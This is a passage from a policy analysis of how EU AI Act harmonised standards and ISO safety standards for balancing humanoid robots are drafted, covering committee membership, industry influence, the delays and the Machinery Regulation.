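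The longest fight over this concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited it, and American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act. The international standards define "risk" as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people against its own opportunities and profits. An expert who sat on both committees said nobody had challenged this definition in SC 42 until the EU's law gave Europeans a reason to.

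The dispute delayed the start of JTC 21's own standard by more than a year. To write it, JTC 21 went through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The resulting standard, EN 18286, was the first that the Commission cited for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026.

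Microsoft kept its place in the drafting, since the same employee was also editing the European text in early 2025. But the companies that wanted the international standard did not get it, even though they had more people and more experience. The European side had a law that defined risk differently and a Commission that could refuse to cite a standard that ignored that law.

### Who sits on JTC 21

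JTC 21 has a Danish secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 of its members, of whom 78 worked for companies or consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society. In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry made up the majority and called this a natural feature of highly technical standards.

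A year later the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The two counts may not conflict. Only 54 of the 143 experts Corporate Europe Observatory counted, or 38%, worked directly for companies, so industry's share depends heavily on how one classifies consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as industry, but some may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. People who care about inclusiveness were also probably more likely to fill it in.

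Neither count measures how much each person does. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Both accounts are anonymous and come from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Some national bodies publish membership lists, which are easier to check. In Britain, two of the 89 members of the national AI committee came from civil society, and in the Netherlands 30 of 52 came from industry.

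National committees instruct the delegations that vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of these delegations, including Ireland's, and in February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 in Microsoft's Dublin office. The head of a delegation must present its national committee's agreed position, so Microsoft did not control three votes. But someone with time to chair the committee and attend every meeting will usually have a good deal of influence over that position.

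Large European companies can use the same method. The Dutch committee included more branches of Philips than civil-society organisations. European start-ups mostly cannot, and rely on bodies such as Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These standards are among the most important for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, with a consumer organisation as co-chair.

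Some posts seem to go to whoever is willing to do the work. James Davenport of the University of Bath leads the working group on data and bias, although Britain has left the EU. In his slides on the committee's work, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he marked the part on measuring bias "help welcomed" and advised listeners to ask their national body to nominate them.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. None of them can vote on JTC 21's strategic decisions. Together, their grants average about €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute and infrastructure every hour in the third quarter of 2026. Tripling the grants would cost far less than anything the EU is doing to help its developers catch up.

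### Late standards

The Commission first asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. The first standard was cited three years and five months after the request. By then legislators had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026).

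The standards are delayed partly because the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and engineers have no settled way to specify how much bias is too much. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately slowed JTC 21 because they preferred to work through ISO, but they offered no proof. The dispute over the quality-management standard would have taken time even if everyone had argued in good faith. The delay hurts companies with few lawyers most, because they have the greatest need for a ready-made way to comply.

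The attempts to speed up standard-setting may reduce small participants' influence. Now that an AI standard can skip the formal vote, the public enquiry matters more. Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body, and for a start-up or a charity this is the best chance to change a text. But the calendar that JTC 21 received at a meeting in Copenhagen sets strict time limits for experts to deal with comments, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Experts who have to hurry will find it easier to reject an awkward comment than to rewrite a chapter.

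The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would move the decisions from private experts to officials, who would need the technical knowledge for which the EU turned to standards bodies.

### A safety standard for robots that must balance

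An emergency stop cuts the power to a malfunctioning robot arm and the arm stops, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Agility Robotics' Digit, an American humanoid about 1.8 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms, collapsed at a trade fair in March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported. No existing ISO standard covered this danger in factories. According to the reasons for a new standard published by the British trade association MTA, ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, its industrial robot standard does not deal with the risks of moving around, and its service robot standard does not apply to industrial sites.

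The new project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could fall without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The table shows its progress, using dates from MTA, ISO, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025) and Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
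|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Spring 2025 | National bodies gather comments (the British deadline was 12 April) |
| Working draft | June 2025 onwards | Experts write the text in a working group |
| Committee draft | Reached by June 2026 | The committee's national members review the text |
| Draft and final draft standard | Still to come in June 2026 | Countries vote, with a 75% threshold each time |
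| Publication | About mid-2028 | The project has a three-year timetable from July 2025 |

American companies have led the work from the start. Federico Vicentini, who is responsible for product safety at Boston Dynamics, chairs the ISO working group. Boston Dynamics is based in Massachusetts but controlled by Hyundai of South Korea. Kevin Reese, a safety engineer at Agility, is the project leader. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) names both men as leaders of the American delegation, along with Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American robotics trade association. Franklin and Reese also explained the coming rules to the industry at A3's 2025 safety conference, in a session called *Humanoids, Legged Robotics, & Other Mobile Robot Developments*.

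The working group meets for several days at a time, and smaller groups write text between meetings, according to Novanta, an American supplier of robot components that takes part. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that 40 to 50 experts attended one meeting in Barcelona. ISO does not list the members of its working groups, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the experts in Barcelona were European or Chinese. The parent committee, ISO/TC 299, has 33 participating countries and a Swedish secretariat. The working group's leaders are American, but it is unclear how far they dominate the discussion.

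Novanta, an American company, says it takes part in standards work because participants learn early what customers and regulators will expect, and help decide those expectations. Büthe and Mattli describe the same benefit.

### What the leaders' position may change

Vicentini wants the standard to set the goal and leave the method to the designer. Agility, for example, is giving its Digit robot a fixed amount of time to reach a safe state when someone comes too close. The robot may drop what it is carrying and get down on all fours before it switches off. Requiring an immediate power cut would forbid this and make people less safe, but requiring Agility's method would be just as bad for a company whose robot cannot crouch.

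Leaving the method open is sensible while nobody knows which one is best. It also suits the companies already selling these robots, because they will not have to redesign them. But without an agreed test, an inspector cannot easily check whether a robot meets the goal. Robot makers could end up assessing their own robots' falls, much as frontier developers assess their own models.

The standard's scope also matches the leaders' products. Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot, and is developing Atlas, a humanoid. The standard will cover both because it is based on balance rather than human shape, which makes engineering sense because a falling robot is dangerous whatever it looks like. But it won't cover a humanoid on a wheeled base that stays upright when the power fails. Two of the European entrants, Hexagon and Embodied AI, have chosen wheels, so the standard will apply to them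 only if their robots need power to stay upright.

The standard will not apply in homes, shops or hospitals, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. ISO plans to cover fitting a balancing robot into a particular production line in a second part.

### Industrial arms and home robots

European companies are in a stronger position on ISO 10218, the older standard for industrial robots, which covers the arms that ABB and KUKA make. Ireland is not a large maker of robots, yet ABB, KUKA and Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, all sit on its robotics committee, according to the committee's annual report (NSAI, *Annual Report 2025*). So do American companies such as Rockwell and Boston Scientific, and an engineer at the American chipmaker Analog Devices chaired the committee for five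 years. Like Microsoft, European robot makers evidently join the national committees of countries where they have branches. Foreign takeovers affect these seats too, because KUKA's Chinese owner can decide whether to keep paying for the work.

Ireland's experience also shows that a vote gives a country little influence if it doesn't send experts to the meetings. Irish experts attended every international meeting on ISO 10218 from 2017 to 2022. In 2025, Ireland sent one expert to two of the working group's four meetings and no one to the other two. Ireland's committee voted in 17 of that year's 28 international ballots. The EU's 27 countries have much less power over a standard if many of them don't send anyone to the drafting meetings and then don't vote.

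ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, at least seven years after Irish experts began following the revision. The balancing-robot standard has a shorter, three-year timetable, partly because the rapid growth in humanoid shipments makes it more urgent. It may also be easier to write a first standard than to change one that thousands of factories already rely on.

Home robots come under a third standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is revising for the first time in twelve years. The new text covers identifying hazards, assessing risks and different ways of using a robot, and was entering final approval in May 2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, criticised it in an interview summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) for setting no limits, proposing no test methods and having no means of enforcement.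 The last complaint is a little unfair, because enforcement is up to governments. The lack of limits and tests is more serious, because the people living with a home robot have had no safety training and may include children.

### The humanoid study group and Chinese standards

Work on humanoid standards also goes on outside ISO. A study group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association, spent more than a year studying gaps in current standards. It had over 60 members and was led by Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another American standards organisation (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). Its final report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and 14 others, 2025), identifies stability as the main obstacle and proposes that ASTM write the test methods, IEEE the performance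 measures and ISO the safety thresholds.

The proposal would put two of the three parts of the job in organisations based in the United States. Both are open to foreigners, and Ingo Keller, who co-wrote the report, works at Heriot-Watt University in Scotland. But they do not give each country a vote, so the EU's 27 votes would not count there. If ISO sets only a goal, the test for whether a robot has met it may matter more than the goal.

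The same report sorts 169 humanoid models by the region where their makers are headquartered. China and the rest of Asia have the most, the Americas come second, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa are a distant third. The group nevertheless had American leadership, as the ISO project does.

China is also writing national standards for humanoid robots. Its government can adopt them without an international vote, and because Chinese makers dominate the market, these standards could affect more robots in the next few years than any ISO standard. They have no legal force in Europe, where Chinese robots must meet EU law, so Chinese makers who want to export have a reason to take part in ISO too.

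ISO has also begun work on humanoid training data, which China collects on a larger scale than anyone else. *ISO/WD 26264-1* (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2026) covers the quality, security and privacy of datasets for every kind of humanoid, from creation to deletion. Study of the working draft began in April 2026. European companies have few centres for collecting this data, but they will have to use it or supply it to customers, and the EU has firm views on privacy. If they waited for the ballot to get involved, they would be late to influence the standard.

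### The Machinery Regulation

Standards for robots gain legal weight in Europe through the EU's machinery law. The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, so any robot that a manufacturer puts on the market from that day must meet the new rules. Like the AI Act, the Regulation applies to everyone who sells in the EU, wherever they make the machine.

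Several of its requirements are relevant to humanoid robots. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The manufacturer's risk assessment must account for how a machine that learns will behave after it is sold. If machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function, an independent testing body must certify the machine, not the manufacturer. The AI requirements that the 2026 amendments moved into this law will apply in addition to these.

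Vicentini's working group is deciding what counts as bringing a two-legged robot to a safe position. According to the Irish committee, Europe usually adopts an ISO standard of this kind and then harmonises it with the machinery law where applicable. The American-led standard could therefore become the easiest way for NEURA or Agile Robots to comply with European law. Until it is ready, probably in 2028, each maker of balancing robots has to show by other means that its machine is safe. That is harder for a young company than for a large one, and it applies to Unitree and Agility as much as to the Europeans.

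The EU can refuse a standard, and its reviewers are hard to satisfy. Of 243 reviews of harmonised standards between March 2024 and March 2025, 198 found the standard non-compliant, 14 found it conditionally compliant and 31 found it compliant. Reviewers also sent comments on ISO 10218, and the international working group met to resolve them with as few technical changes as possible. Experts who want access to the European market therefore have a reason to write standards that comply with European law from the start, even when nobody from Europe is leading the work.

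This power is better suited to blocking standards than to shaping them. After a rejection, the experts have to revise their own draft, and companies have no standard to follow in the meantime. A rejection rate of four in five also suggests that the experts often do not know what the reviewers want. The Commission had officials attend JTC 21's meetings partly to find such problems earlier, and the same approach would make sense for humanoid robots.

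### Firms, market share and money

Market share and the number of firms don't explain who leads these committees. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, but an engineer from Boston Dynamics chairs the working group on balancing robots. Agility, which provides the project leader, reported no robot sales in the first half of 2026. If sales determined who got that role, it would go to AgiBot or Unitree.

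The money and time that companies spend on taking part are a better guide to who shapes the standards. Microsoft sends several people to JTC 21, chairs national delegations and provides editors, and volunteer groups with one representative find it hard to keep up. Even so, the companies that spent more did not win the argument over the quality-management standard. A few senior engineers and their travel cost perhaps a million euros a year. This is little for the industry, and NEURA or Mistral could easily afford it.

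Starting early also seems to have mattered. Boston Dynamics and Agility had worked on balancing robots for years before the project began, and they took on the jobs of chair and project leader. This supports Büthe and Mattli's view that being first is valuable, but not their view that American companies are at a disadvantage in ISO, perhaps because A3 does for American robot makers what a national standards body does for European ones. Prather's 2025 slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, show the disorder Büthe and Mattli had in mind by inviting engineers to choose between efforts at ASTM, IEEE, ISO and several other bodies, though the Americans coped with it in this case.

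This evidence comes from only two committees, and both keep their membership lists private. But the public information suggests that Europe can have a large say in technical standards despite its shortage of frontier developers and humanoid makers. European robot-arm makers already do. Europe's humanoid makers have less excuse for lacking influence, because the second part of ISO 25785, on fitting balancing robots into workplaces, is still to come, and Europe has plenty of companies that know how to install robots in factories. One of those companies could bring a draft to the robotics committee's next meeting, in Stockholm in April 2027.
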